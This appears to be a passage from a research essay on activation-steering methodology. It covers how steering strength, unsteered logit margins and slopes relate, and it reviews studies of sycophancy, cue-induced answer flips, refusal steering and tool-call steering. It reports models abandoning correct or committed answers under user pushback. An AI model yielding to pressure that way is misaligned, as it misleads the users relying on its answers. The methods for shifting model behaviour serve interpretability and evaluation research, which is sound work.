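Plotting the margin lost, m0 − m(α), against steering strength shows whether curvature alone could explain a difference between confident and uncertain items. In the first illustration, all five questions have the same curve, and their normalized thresholds differ only because they flip at different points along it. If the confident items' curves were lower from the start, the direction would be acting less strongly on them.

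Comparing slopes over a common range of strengths removes the same problem numerically. Between strengths of 0 and 1, the margin of every question in the first illustration falls by 0.91 logits, including the question that starts with a margin of 6 and never flips. The researcher should choose the range before looking at the thresholds, and all items must remain coherent under all directions within it.

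The slope near zero strength doesn't describe the effect at large strengths, so two directions may rank differently on uncertain and confident items. Suppose a second direction removes 20(1 − exp(−α/40)) logits. Its initial slope is 0.5, half that of the first direction, but its ceiling is 20 logits instead of 5.

| Unsteered margin | Threshold, first direction | Threshold, second direction |
|---|---|---|
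| 1 | 1.12 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 8.05 | 8.93 |
| 6 | never flips | 14.27 |

The first direction flips uncertain answers at about half the strength the second needs, but only the second can flip the most confident answer, so neither is stronger overall. The slope over the common range and the greatest loss at usable strengths together describe both differences, which a single threshold can't do.

### Estimating thresholds that steering didn't reach

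When some items have thresholds above a shared limit, the simplest correction is to keep those items and rank them last. In the comparison of A and B, the median over all five questions is then 6 for A and "above 10" for B. This method needs no assumption about where B's missing thresholds are, but it gives an exact median only if more than half of the items flip.

The limit on steering strength often differs between items because some become incoherent at lower strengths than others. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when patients leave a study before it ends, and they handle it with survival analysis. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of items that remain unflipped at each strength. At each strength where an item flips, it multiplies the current share by the fraction of items still under observation that didn't flip.

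Suppose that three of five items flip, at strengths of 1, 2 and 6. Another becomes incoherent at 4 and the last is still unflipped at 10, the highest strength tested. The estimated share of unflipped items develops as follows:

1. At a strength of 1, one of five items flips, which leaves 80%.
2. At 2, one of the remaining four flips, which leaves 80% × 3/4 = 60%.
3. At 4, one item drops out without flipping. The share stays at 60%, but only two items are left under observation.
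4. At 6, one of those two flips, which leaves 60% × 1/2 = 30%.

The share first drops to half or less at a strength of 6, so the estimated median is 6. The median of the flipped items alone is 2.

This method assumes that an item that drops out would have been as likely to flip later as the items that stayed. The assumption fails if confident items tend to become incoherent earlier. Without this assumption, the median in this example could be from just above 4 to 6, depending on when the item that dropped out would have flipped.

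A regression for censored data weakens the assumption by including the unsteered margin. The assumption then only has to hold among items with similar margins. The regression can use the earlier equation for log α*, with terms for log m0 and the concept. An item that flipped contributes the probability that its threshold lies between the last strength without a flip and the first with one, which also accounts for a coarse grid. An unflipped item contributes the probability that its threshold exceeds the item's own limit. To calculate these probabilities, the researcher has to assume a distribution for the thresholds, such as a normal distribution of their logarithms around the fitted line.

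Standard survival methods assume that every unflipped item would flip eventually. Anti-steerable items and items with a ceiling below their margin would not, so including them would push the estimated thresholds up. Most of these items can be identified from their margin curves, and their share should be reported next to the estimated median, both for the steering direction and for matched random directions. For example, if 120 of 200 items flipped, 30 were still losing margin at the limit, 20 had levelled off and 30 had moved the wrong way, the median would apply only to the 150 items in the first two groups. The median for another direction might apply to a different subset of the same 200 items.

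## What studies find when they compare confident and uncertain items

No published study appears to report both each item's unsteered logit margin and the steering strength at which its answer flips. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* records the two answers' logit difference for each test question with and without steering, but doesn't search for the strength at which the answer flips. Bodin and colleagues found flip strengths for single prompts but didn't record margins. Becker and colleagues report that steering at ordinary strengths barely affected about a quarter of their prompts. A multiplier of 8 moved almost all of these prompts but often made the output less coherent. The paper doesn't relate this resistance to the unsteered margins.

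*RAPTOR* (2026) calculates a minimal steering strength for each prompt, α* = m0/s, where m0 is the distance to a target logit and s is the slope along the steering direction. The logit comes from a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in the model's activations. Steering always brought the probe's logit to its target, but that doesn't establish that the model's answer changed.

The remaining evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from experiments that change the prompt instead of steering. A user's objection has no steering strength, but it can lower the margin, and the answer flips once the drop exceeds the starting margin. These experiments can show how flips depend on confidence, but not that a given steering direction behaves the same way.

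### Conversational pressure near a tie

Huang and Zhang tested eleven commercial models on moral scenarios in which a user pushes back on the model's verdict. In the matched control, they replayed the same conversation without the pushback. The effect is the share of verdicts that changed with the pushback minus the share that changed without it.

One study sampled 21 verdicts per scenario before the pushback, then compared uncertain scenarios, where at least 4 verdicts disagreed with the majority, with scenarios where all 21 agreed. When the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, the effect was 39.7 percentage points larger on the uncertain scenarios, pooled over ten models. The pool excludes an eleventh model, which the researchers added after fixing their main tests. For a mildly worded challenge that named no alternative verdict, the difference was 36.5 points. Nine of the ten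 models showed the pattern, and Claude Opus 5 didn't shift at any level of confidence.

The unanimous scenarios still contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that the opinion moved most. Each unanimous scenario contributed little on average, but there were many more of them.

With Claude Sonnet 5, the opposing opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 91.7 points on ten uncertain scenarios and by 17.5 points on the unanimous ones. Pushback might act less strongly on confident answers, but differences in starting margin could also produce this gap. At a sampling temperature of 1, a rise of 91.7 points requires the pushback to remove at least 6.3 logits of margin on average. Suppose it removed exactly 6.3 logits from every scenario, and that just before the second answer a third of the unanimous scenarios had margins of 6.3 and the rest had margins of 12. The average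 rise among the unanimous scenarios would then be 17 points, close to the measured 17.5. Agreement between samples saturates at high margins, so we can't tell from the 21 verdicts whether the margins were like this.

Confidence doesn't explain everything in these data, however. The models' ranking by susceptibility to opinions was almost unrelated to their ranking by susceptibility to challenges (average correlation −0.01), although different wordings of the same kind of pushback produced similar rankings (0.82 for opinions and 0.88 for civil challenges). The opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38.1 points, while the mild challenge raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Both kinds of pushback started from the same scenarios and committed answers, and therefore the same margins, so the models must have differed in how strongly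 each kind moved them.

### Separating the margin from the push

In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) gave 56 open models factual questions with a correct and a false answer, then added text that favoured the false one. For each question, they measured the correct answer's margin in logits without the added text and how much the text changed that margin. This is the closest prompt-based counterpart to the missing steering data, but each text has a fixed strength, so the results don't provide a threshold.

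Changing the text while keeping the questions the same had a large effect on how many answers flipped. When a user favoured the false answer but claimed to be very unsure, 17% of answers flipped, compared with 55% for a supposed expert. Fewer than 1% flipped when the text had a social element but endorsed no answer. The starting margins were identical in these comparisons, so the differences in flip rate come from the text.

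Instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, raised the starting margin by a median of 10.75 logits. The added text moved the tuned models' margins 2.67 logits further than the untuned models', so the tuned models would seem easier to push if one looked only at the logits lost. But the rate at which their answers flipped fell from 23.3% to 16.3%.

The logit scale accounts for most of that apparent sensitivity. Margins in the tuned models were 3.9 times as spread out as in the untuned ones. After De Marez and colleagues divided push and margin by each model's own spread, the difference in push was too small to distinguish from zero, while the gain in margin remained large. On average, then, the tuned models were more robust mainly because of their larger starting margins, but in small models tuning sometimes made answers easier to flip.

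A larger median margin doesn't necessarily mean fewer flips, because flips depend on the items close to the boundary. When the text offered a bribe for the false answer, the typical question still had a larger margin after tuning. But tuning prevented 327 flips that occurred in the untuned models and introduced 301 new ones, so the flip rate barely changed. A steering study that reports only the median margin for each concept could miss a similar mismatch between margins and flips.

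A similar pattern appears in single tokens when an image is changed. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) altered images slightly, for instance by shifting the exposure, and collected cases where a vision-language model's final answer changed. Of the tokens at which the responses to the original and altered images diverged, 93.0% had a gap of less than 0.3 between the two highest probabilities, compared with 11.7% of the other tokens.

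Jung and colleagues' counts of 2,775 diverging and 88,071 other tokens imply that about 20% of the low-gap tokens diverged, compared with about 0.25% of the rest. Near-ties were therefore far more likely to diverge, but most did not. These rates apply only to responses whose final answer flipped. They also used steering to restore the original answers, but only at tokens with a small gap. This avoids disturbing stable answers, but it doesn't test how steering would affect confident tokens.

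### How well confidence predicts a flip

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested how much confidence keeps an answer from changing in response to a misleading cue. Each cue, such as a statement that the user thinks the answer is B, points to a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. The researchers measured confidence without the cue, then checked which correct answers changed to the cued option.

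Confidence predicted these flips with a mean AUROC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The score would be 1 if every cue removed the same number of logits from the margin and the margin were measured against the cued option. The push, meaning the number of logits a cue removes, could therefore vary widely. For example, suppose half the answers flip, and margin and push are independent and log-normally distributed. An AUROC of 0.69 would then mean that the standard deviation of the log push is about 2.2 times that of the log margin.

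That ratio may be too high because Gupta and colleagues measured confidence as the correct answer's lead over the next best option rather than over the option the cue favours. An answer that looks uncertain by this measure may still have a large lead over the cued option.

They also tried to change confidence by steering. They computed a direction from the difference between activations on high- and low-confidence questions, and found 13 usable combinations of model and layer, where steering changed confidence while accuracy without the cue stayed high. As confidence rose, answers flipped less often in seven combinations and more often in the other six. In one layer of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, steering moved confidence by up to 0.41, but the flip rate changed by at most 0.03. The result was more intuitive at one layer of the untuned Gemma-2-9B, where raising confidence from 0.21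 to 0.33 lowered the flip rate from 70% to 55%.

These results may still be consistent with the threshold formula, in which a larger margin protects the answer, because steering may have changed the cue's push as well as the margin. For example, a direction that doubled every logit would raise confidence without changing any answer, with or without the cue. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it does show that raising a measure of confidence isn't enough to make answers robust.

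Comparing training stages isolates the effect of a cue better. In the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 model families, Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option before and after the last stage of reinforcement learning. The effect was larger after that stage in 12 of 13 comparisons, while confidence on the questions without a cue did not reliably fall. Training seems to have strengthened the effect of the cues while leaving baseline confidence much the same.

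### One steering direction, two kinds of agreement

The clearest steering evidence comes from *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026). Buchan told Llama-3-8B-Instruct that a user held some opinion and asked whether it agreed, yes or no, and in a separate run gave the user the opposite opinion. The model agreed with both sides on seven topics, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets, which Buchan classed as sycophantic. On six factual topics, the model agreed with the true statement at least 55% of the time and almost never with the false one.

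Buchan built a difference-of-means vector pointing from agreement to disagreement, and added it at layer 8, scaled by 2. Sycophantic agreement started at 93.2% and fell by 88.9%. Agreement with true statements started at 95.7% and fell by only 14.3%. Random directions, tested on a subset of items, produced drops that differed by 7.3 points, compared with 74.6 for the real direction.

Buchan argues that baseline differences can't explain the result. If steering only removed more agreement where there was more to remove, two groups that started at about the same rate should have fallen by about the same amount. This rules out an explanation based on starting rates, but not one based on starting margins, which can differ widely when both rates are this close to 100%.

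The two-sided design is itself a reason to expect larger margins for some facts. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Buchan. It uses log-odds of agreement as the margins, which are about 11% larger than the logit margins because Buchan sampled at a temperature of 0.9.

1. Suppose that the casual prompt adds the same preference for agreeing, b, on every topic, and that the model's own view adds c for one side and subtracts c for the other.
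2. On sycophantic topics, c cancels when we average the two sides. An agreement rate of 93.2% then gives b ≈ 2.6.
3. The model never agreed in 20 samples that the Earth is flat. With 95% confidence, its log-odds of agreeing were at most −1.8, so b − c ≤ −1.8 and c is at least 4.4.
4. The log-odds of agreeing that the Earth is round are b + c, or at least 7.0.

This lower bound is more than two and a half times the sycophantic margin, although the observed rates, 100% and 93.2%, differ by only 6.8 percentage points. The same lower bound applies to the statements that evolution is true and that the moon landing was real, because the model always agreed with them and never with their opposites.

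### Could the starting margins explain the whole gap?

Buchan also tested several steering strengths. At a strength of 2, the model agreed with 72% of the true statements, and its agreement with the sycophantic items fell from 93.2% to 9%, a drop of 4.9 in log-odds. We can ask what would happen if steering lowered the log-odds of agreeing with every true statement by the same amount.

| True statement | Unsteered agreement | Agreement after the same push |
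|---|---|---|
| The Earth is round | 100% | up to 100% |
| Evolution is true | 100% | up to 100% |
| The moon landing was real | 100% | up to 100% |
| Humans cause climate change | 95% | 12% |
| Vaccines don't cause autism | 83.3% | 4% |
| Humans and dinosaurs didn't live at the same time | 55% | 1% |

The first three can stay near 100% because their margins may be very large, but the average over all six could still be at most 53%, well below the 72% that Buchan measured. Taken at face value, the rates suggest that steering had a weaker effect on at least some of the facts.

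But the conclusion depends on very few samples. The 95% for climate change comes from a single disagreement, and if that was a fluke, the margin might be much larger. It also isn't clear that all six statements belong in the average. Their listed rates average 88.9%, and they match the reported baseline of 95.7% only without the dinosaur statement. With a larger margin for climate change and the dinosaur statement left out, the highest possible average rises to 81%, and an equal push could then explain the result. Elsewhere in the paper, Buchan gives a fall of 20% for the true statements, which again suggests that the averages cover different sets.

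A second experiment supports the concern about hidden margins. Buchan steered the model on three of the true statements under three different prompts, with the same vector at a strength of 1. Without steering, the model agreed every time under every prompt.

| Prompt | Unsteered agreement | Steered agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Casual conversation between friends | 100% | 96.6% |
| Expert giving an honest assessment | 100% | 93.3% |
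| Neutral question | 100% | 70.0% |

Buchan suggests that the friendly context partly protects factual agreement. It could do so by raising the starting margin or by weakening the effect of steering. If the three statements behaved alike, the steered log-odds under the casual and neutral prompts would differ by about 2.5. The starting log-odds could differ by that much even when every sampled answer agrees, so the 100% baselines don't show that the starting points were equal.

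Buchan looked for an explanation in the activations and found none. The two kinds of agreement occupied different regions, but the steering direction overlapped with both about equally, and the activations had similar lengths and variances. None of these properties measures the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits, so that gap could differ between the two kinds of agreement even if their activations matched on every geometric comparison.

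Steering had a larger effect on topics where the model tended to agree with both sides. Buchan measured this tendency by taking the lower of the two agreement rates for each topic, which correlated with the size of the steering effect at 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Buchan notes that the measure may capture how shallow the agreement is, which would make it roughly a proxy for the margin.

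Comparing the logits for "yes" and "no" would distinguish between these explanations. The prompt asks for one of these words first, so the comparison can be made at the first answer position without changing the task. The data should include every statement at every steering strength under all three prompts, not just group averages, because each explanation may be true of different statements. If steering shrinks the margin between the two logits equally fast for opinions and facts, their starting margins explain the difference. If the first small step shrinks the margin less for facts, the direction acts on them more weakly.

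### What Pinto's baseline test rules out

Pinto measured half-effect strengths in chat and in an agent setting, and each serves as a threshold for a whole set of prompts. In most of the clear results, the agent setting needed less steering than chat, as little as 36% of the chat value in one test on Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B it needed 21% more, but this difference became uncertain when Pinto applied a stricter rule for excluding high strengths.

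The "baseline alignment" that Pinto rejected as an explanation is the cosine between the unsteered activation and the steering direction, not baseline confidence. An activation that already points partly along that direction should need less steering. Pinto found that the cosine differed between the chat and agent settings. In Llama, it was −0.328 in chat and −0.175 in the agent setting, so the agent setting should have needed less steering, but it needed more. Predictions based on the cosine failed in three of the five cases that Pinto could score.

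The cosine describes where an activation lies relative to one direction at one layer, not which answer the model prefers. An activation at right angles to the steering direction has a cosine of zero, but its answer margin could be 0.1 or 10. The cosine and the margin are related only to the extent that the steering direction also separates the two answers, and later layers can change that relationship. Pinto's test therefore doesn't rule out a difference in unsteered margins between chat and agent prompts.

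Such a difference could also explain why the shifts go in both directions, since an agent prompt might move one model closer to the steered behaviour and another further from it. Measuring unsteered margins in both settings would test this directly, if the behaviour can be scored at a fixed answer position. Pinto's outcome is a yes-or-no judgement of a whole response, so it does not measure how close the model was to doing the opposite.

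### A crossed experiment

Buchan's comparison varies the kind of statement and probably also the margin. A better experiment would vary the two separately and test a second direction to see whether any difference is specific to the first.

The design would include uncertain and confident items for both opinions and facts. A researcher would use unsteered runs to match opinions and facts on their margins, so that the two sets overlap, and then steer every item along two directions. Direction P could be Buchan's disagreement direction, and direction Q could be one that pushes towards "no" but comes from unrelated questions. Matched random directions would serve as controls.

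The following predictions are illustrative. Uncertain items have a margin of 1 logit and confident items a margin of 6. Each unit of strength normally reduces the margin by 0.5 logits for P and 0.25 for Q, or by half as much if the item resists steering. Each cell gives the threshold for an uncertain item, then for a confident one.

| Hypothesis | P, opinions | P, facts | Q, opinions | Q, facts |
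|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slope depends only on the direction | 2, 12 | 2, 12 | 4, 24 | 4, 24 |
| Confident answers resist steering | 2, 24 | 2, 24 | 4, 48 | 4, 48 |
| P acts weakly on facts | 2, 12 | 4, 24 | 4, 24 | 4, 24 |
| Facts resist both directions | 2, 12 | 4, 24 | 4, 24 | 8, 48 |

A study that compared uncertain opinions with confident facts would find higher thresholds for the facts under all four hypotheses. Comparing opinions and facts with equal margins would separate the first two hypotheses from the last two, because only the last two predict that the thresholds would still differ. Testing the second direction would then show whether that difference is specific to P or comes from the facts themselves.

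The researcher should compare slopes over a shared range of small strengths as well as thresholds, because output on a confident item may become incoherent before steering reaches a strength of 24 or 48. They also need the full margin curves to check whether confident items lose less margin from the start or only at high strengths.

It may be hard to find uncertain facts that aren't obscure, and obscurity could also affect the slope. Researchers can check for this by including both familiar and obscure facts at each margin where possible.

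The number of items matters more than the number of samples per item. If the logarithms of the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5 across items, about 10 items in each of two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in slope at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 20% difference with the same probability would take about 120 items per group. Buchan's six true statements could reveal a very large difference, but only if the paper reported their margins individually.

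## What a low threshold says about a representation's importance

A researcher who calls a representation important because its threshold is low could be answering any of three questions:

- How far must steering move the activations before this answer changes? The raw threshold measures this distance.
- How strongly does the direction move the answer? The slope measures this.
- Does the model rely on the representation when nobody is steering it? Neither the threshold nor the slope settles this.

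An engineer who only wants a model to refuse a certain request can use the raw threshold alone, because for that purpose it doesn't matter whether a low threshold comes from a small margin or a steep slope.

Comparing raw thresholds from different questions can make a weak direction look more important than a strong one. A weak direction with a slope of 0.1 flips an uncertain answer with a margin of 0.2 at a strength of 2, while a strong direction with a slope of 1 needs a strength of 8 to flip a confident answer with a margin of 8.

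### What a random direction would need

Steering with matched random directions shows how much of a low threshold any push would have produced. For example, suppose the gradient of the margin has length 4 in a 4,096-dimensional space. A random direction typically has a cosine of size 1/64 with the gradient, so its slope has a typical size of 4/64 = 0.0625. The table compares a random direction of that slope, pointing the right way, with a concept direction whose slope is 0.5.

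| Unsteered margin | Threshold, random direction | Threshold, concept direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 96 | 12 |

On either question, the concept direction needs an eighth of the strength that the random direction needs. But if the researcher tested the random direction on the uncertain question and the concept direction on the confident one, the thresholds would be 3.2 and 12, and the random direction would look almost four times as effective. Controls therefore have to use the same questions and target answers as the steering direction.

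Half of random directions widen the margin, and the slopes of the others range from almost zero to a few times the typical size. At a strength of 12, about 39% of random directions would flip the uncertain answer, but practically none would flip the confident one, because that takes a slope eight times the typical size. Flipping an uncertain answer at a strength of 12 is therefore weak evidence of a concept direction's importance. The concept direction's threshold of 0.4 is much better evidence, since a random direction would need a slope of 0.5 to match it.

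On confident items, the controls usually have no measurable threshold, because a model is unlikely to stay coherent at a strength of 96. The researcher can still compare slopes over small strengths.

### Random directions in recent studies

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran a random-direction control on answers grouped by confidence. They gave three models 4,000 trivia questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. When none of the six answers was correct, they called the error uncertain if the greedy answer recurred in at most two of the five samples, and confident if it recurred in at least four. They then steered the models towards "unknown" and counted how many of these wrong answers became abstentions.

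| Model | Uncertain errors, "unknown" direction | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors, "unknown" direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +44 points | +7 | +5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 | +9 | +4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +18 | +1 | +2 |

In all three models, the "unknown" direction had a clearly larger effect on uncertain errors than the random direction did. But in Llama and Qwen, the random direction affected uncertain errors more than the "unknown" direction affected confident ones, similar to the calculation above. Random directions also affected uncertain errors more than confident ones, and this difference grew with steering strength. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that steering in any direction changes uncertain answers.

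They matched the directions by side effect instead of length, choosing for each one the strength at which it changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by a fixed amount. This keeps a direction from looking more effective just because it disturbs the model more. However, the groups are based on agreement between samples, so the margins over "I don't know" remain unknown, and the direction may also have had a shallower slope on the confident errors.

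*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines how a model's answer to one question influences its answer to the next, and repeats the control at each level of confidence. It uses ablation, which removes the part of the activation along a direction. Ablating the relevant direction left an average of 6% of the influence in every confidence bin across 19 instruction-tuned models, while ablating a random direction left 99% to 100%. If the effect came only from near-ties, it would have faded in the more confident bins.

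Random directions can shift the log-odds one way on average, even though the gradient calculation implies that they should cancel out, since half push each way. *Playing Devil's Advocate* steered two models away from agreeing with users, using vectors for personas such as a skeptic or a judge, and compared them with ten random vectors at the same strength. In Gemma 2 27B, the random vectors lowered the log-odds of agreement by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the three critical personas fell 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond that average. In Qwen 3 32B, the random vectors lowered the log-odds by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the personas fell only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average.

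The paper accepts that part of Qwen's response may be a general sensitivity to disturbance. Baseline confidence might explain why that response had a consistent sign. Without steering, Qwen sided with the user in 84% of cases and Gemma in 59.7%. If a large disturbance shrinks every margin towards zero, a model that mostly agrees will agree less, and the drop will be larger where the initial preference was stronger.

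How researchers summarize the control matters too. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) steered a Qwen model along one of two directions for rule-based and consequence-based moral reasoning. At a strength of 40, the direction changed the logit difference between the answers by 1.715 on average, compared with 0.778 and 0.640 for two random vectors. These averages ignore the sign of each change, so a random vector that raised half the logit differences and lowered the other half would still score well above zero. Two random vectors are also too few to estimate how widely such scores vary.

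A stricter control computes the steering vector by the same method but shuffles the labels, which removes only the vector's meaning. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) includes both shuffled-label vectors and random vectors of the same length. A shuffled-label vector is computed from real activations, so it points in directions along which they vary. A random vector mostly points in directions that the model rarely uses, so it may be too weak a control.

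### Steep slopes that come from the output weights

A representation can beat every control without being important. Khorasani and colleagues proved that, at the last layer, the fastest way to turn "yes" into "no" is to add the output weights for "no" minus those for "yes". This works for yes/no questions on any topic because it acts on the answer words and bypasses whatever the model computed about the question. A concept direction that partly overlaps with this difference will have a steep slope for the same reason.

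In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that this kind of alignment predicts steering success well. Billa used the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to an earlier layer's activations to find the top-ranked token. A concept's score at a layer is the share of prompts for which that token is the correct answer. Billa compared each concept's highest score across layers with the largest rise in the target's probability under steering. Over 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

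Part of that correlation comes from concepts that score near zero and barely respond to steering. Among concepts with scores above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in two Qwen models and Llama-8B. Billa also measured the overlap directly, as the weight the output layer gives the target token when applied to the steering vector. This weight correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84 in three models.

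A steep slope often means that the direction has a short path to the answer token. The model may or may not use that path when it answers without steering.

A shallow slope doesn't prove that a representation is unimportant either. When Gemma-2-2B had to continue sequences such as the days of the week, a small trained network could recover the next item from layer 5 in 91% of prompts, although the logit lens recovered none before layer 18. Steering at layer 13 had no measurable effect. Yet the model presumably later uses the information in those layers, unless the trained network was mostly computing the next item itself.

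One of Billa's exceptions, the gender concept, had a high logit-lens score of 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes the small rise to a baseline that was already about 0.4, which left little room. But 0.4 is near the point where a push has its largest effect on a probability. Adding one logit would raise a probability of 0.4 to 0.64, and a rise of 0.012 corresponds to only about 0.05 logits. The direction therefore seems to have had a very shallow slope, unless the average of 0.4 combines prompts near 0% with prompts near 100%.

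The slope also depends on which direction the researcher uses to represent the concept. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions, from one that adjusts for how activations vary within each class to the plain difference of means. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that best separated the two classes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means scored 0.60 to 0.89. Yet for truthfulness, the best-separating direction moved the answer margin only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did at the same side effect. One of these directions could therefore have a low threshold and the other a high one without the two results contradicting each other about truthfulness.

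### Removing a direction instead of adding it

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out which claims each kind of evidence supports, using refusal as an example. If changing the activations at some layer changes how often the model refuses, a researcher may claim that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not yet that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

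Removing a direction from an otherwise normal run is more informative about whether a model relies on it than a low steering threshold is. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablating a direction cut the number of derailed responses from 21 to 9 of 50 on one half of the test items, and from 23 to 5 of 50 on the other. When a random direction was ablated instead, 19 and 23 responses still derailed, respectively. The study removed the direction at all 80 layers because later layers can write it back if it's missing from only one.

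Steering along a direction can change a model's output even in layers where ablating it has little effect. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, computed a direction that separates English from Chinese text in Qwen 3.5-2B. At layer 18, steering English prompts along it turned 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random directions of the same length. Steering from Chinese to English also worked across the middle layers. But ablating the direction in early or middle layers left the Chinese share at its usual 89%, and only at the last layer did ablation reduce it sharply, to 17.6%. Either the model doesn't depend on the direction in the middle layers, or later layers restore it. Successful steering in the middle layers doesn't show which is true.

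Ablation also has weaknesses. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives a simple case in which two coordinates carry the same information. Deleting one ruins a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read the other without any loss. In models trained on a bracket-matching task, deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy by nearly a third, even though a refitted probe performed as well as before. The models were fragile to the loss of that direction, but the information was still available elsewhere.

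A small ablation effect can also be misleading. If the activations have only a small component along a direction, removing it changes little, whether or not the model uses it. *Refit the Probe* therefore interprets a result only if the direction carries at least three times as much of the activations' energy (their squared size) as a random direction.

### When the concept itself produced the margin

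The model may be confident in its unsteered answer because of the concept. In that case, adjusting for the unsteered margin can remove part of the effect the researcher wanted to study.

Suppose a concept supports the original answer. Let k be how far the activation already extends along its direction, s the slope, and u the logits of margin that come from everything else:

m0 = sk + u

Steering away from the concept reduces k by α, so the answer flips at:

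α* = k + u/s

The following illustration uses a slope of 0.5 for three questions.

| | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of the concept (k) | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Margin from other evidence (u) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Unsteered margin | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Raw threshold | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Normalized threshold | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Margin after ablating the concept | 0 | 0 | 4 |

B and C have the same margin, slope and thresholds, but for different reasons. In B, the concept affects the margin, which in turn affects the threshold. In C, unrelated evidence makes the answer confident, and the concept contributes no more than it does in A.

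Normalized thresholds are the right way to test whether the direction acts more weakly on B than on A, and they show that it does not. But dividing by the margin hides how much harder the concept makes B's answer to change. B's threshold is five times A's entirely because more of the concept is present. Statisticians call this mistake over-adjustment. A similar mistake would be to test whether a blood-pressure drug prevents strokes by comparing only patients who end up with the same blood pressure.

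Ablation distinguishes B from C because it removes 5 logits of margin from B and 1 from C. In each case, the amount removed is the concept's contribution, sk, which is closer than the slope to what most people mean by importance. A concept with a high slope (s = 2) that is barely present (k = 0.5) contributes 1 logit to an answer, while one with a low slope (s = 0.5) that is strongly present (k = 10) contributes 5, so ranking them by slope alone would reverse their order.

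The size of the contribution depends on the value that ablation substitutes. The illustration sets k to zero, whereas Srivastav sets the activation's position along the direction to its average over a set of reference texts. If nearly all of those texts contain the concept, this removes only how the current prompt differs from that average.

In Bodin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the right quantity to compare depends on the question. Llama needed less steering to refuse OR-Bench prompts than Alpaca prompts. OR-Bench prompts resemble harmful requests, so the model's representation of harm may well have moved them closer to refusal before any steering. A researcher who wants to know whether the refusal vector acts more strongly on OR-Bench should compare slopes. A researcher who wants to know whether harmful-looking wording brings the model closer to refusing should compare the unsteered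 margins, because adjusting for them would remove the effect being studied. To find how much of that effect comes from the representation of harm, the researcher would have to ablate the representation and record how the margins change.

In Buchan's comparison of sycophantic and factual agreement, by contrast, much of the margin on factual agreement probably comes from the model's knowledge. Adjusting for the margin makes sense if the question is whether the disagreement direction acts equally on both kinds of agreement.

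### Shifting answers without telling cases apart

A direction that strongly affects an answer may carry no information about when that answer is right. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* uses two measures from signal-detection theory to separate these properties in models that must decide whether to act, for example by calling a tool. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes cases that call for action from those that don't. The criterion, c, measures the model's general bias against acting.

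Both come from the hit rate H, the share of warranted cases in which the model acts, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of unwarranted cases in which it acts anyway. With z as the inverse of the normal distribution function:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In this invented example, steering makes a model act more often in two different ways:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
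|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Steering shifts the criterion | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Steering improves sensitivity | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |

A researcher who tests only cases where acting is right would see the same 15-point rise both times and miss the difference in false alarms.

The margins explain why simple steering tends to shift the criterion. If a direction reduces every question's margin by the same number of logits, the questions stay in the same order, from most to least likely to make the model act. The model then acts more often both when it should and when it shouldn't, starting with the near-ties, and gets no better at telling the two apart. To change sensitivity, steering has to change some margins more than others.

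*Sensitivity or Criterion?* steered five models and tested them on 600 requests, half of which called for a tool. Steering raised Mistral-Small-24B's tool-call rate from 37% to 55% and lowered its criterion from 0.39 to −0.13, but accuracy dropped by 3.2 percentage points. Accuracy changed by no more than four points in any of the five models. Sensitivity (d′) stayed nearly constant partly because the researchers picked the steering strength that moved the criterion furthest while keeping d′ within 25% of its starting value.

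The researchers extended the test to sixteen models and found a significant shift towards acting in eleven. Only four of these passed the controls. In those four, the shift was at least three times as large as the shift from any of three other directions of the same length. At least half of the shift remained after they removed the parts of the direction that overlapped with refusal, sycophancy and general engagement.

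Training on correct answers raised accuracy on new questions by 17 to 24 points in four models and increased their sensitivity. Training the same models to imitate steered copies of themselves moved the criterion but did not significantly change sensitivity, and it raised accuracy by only one to five points.

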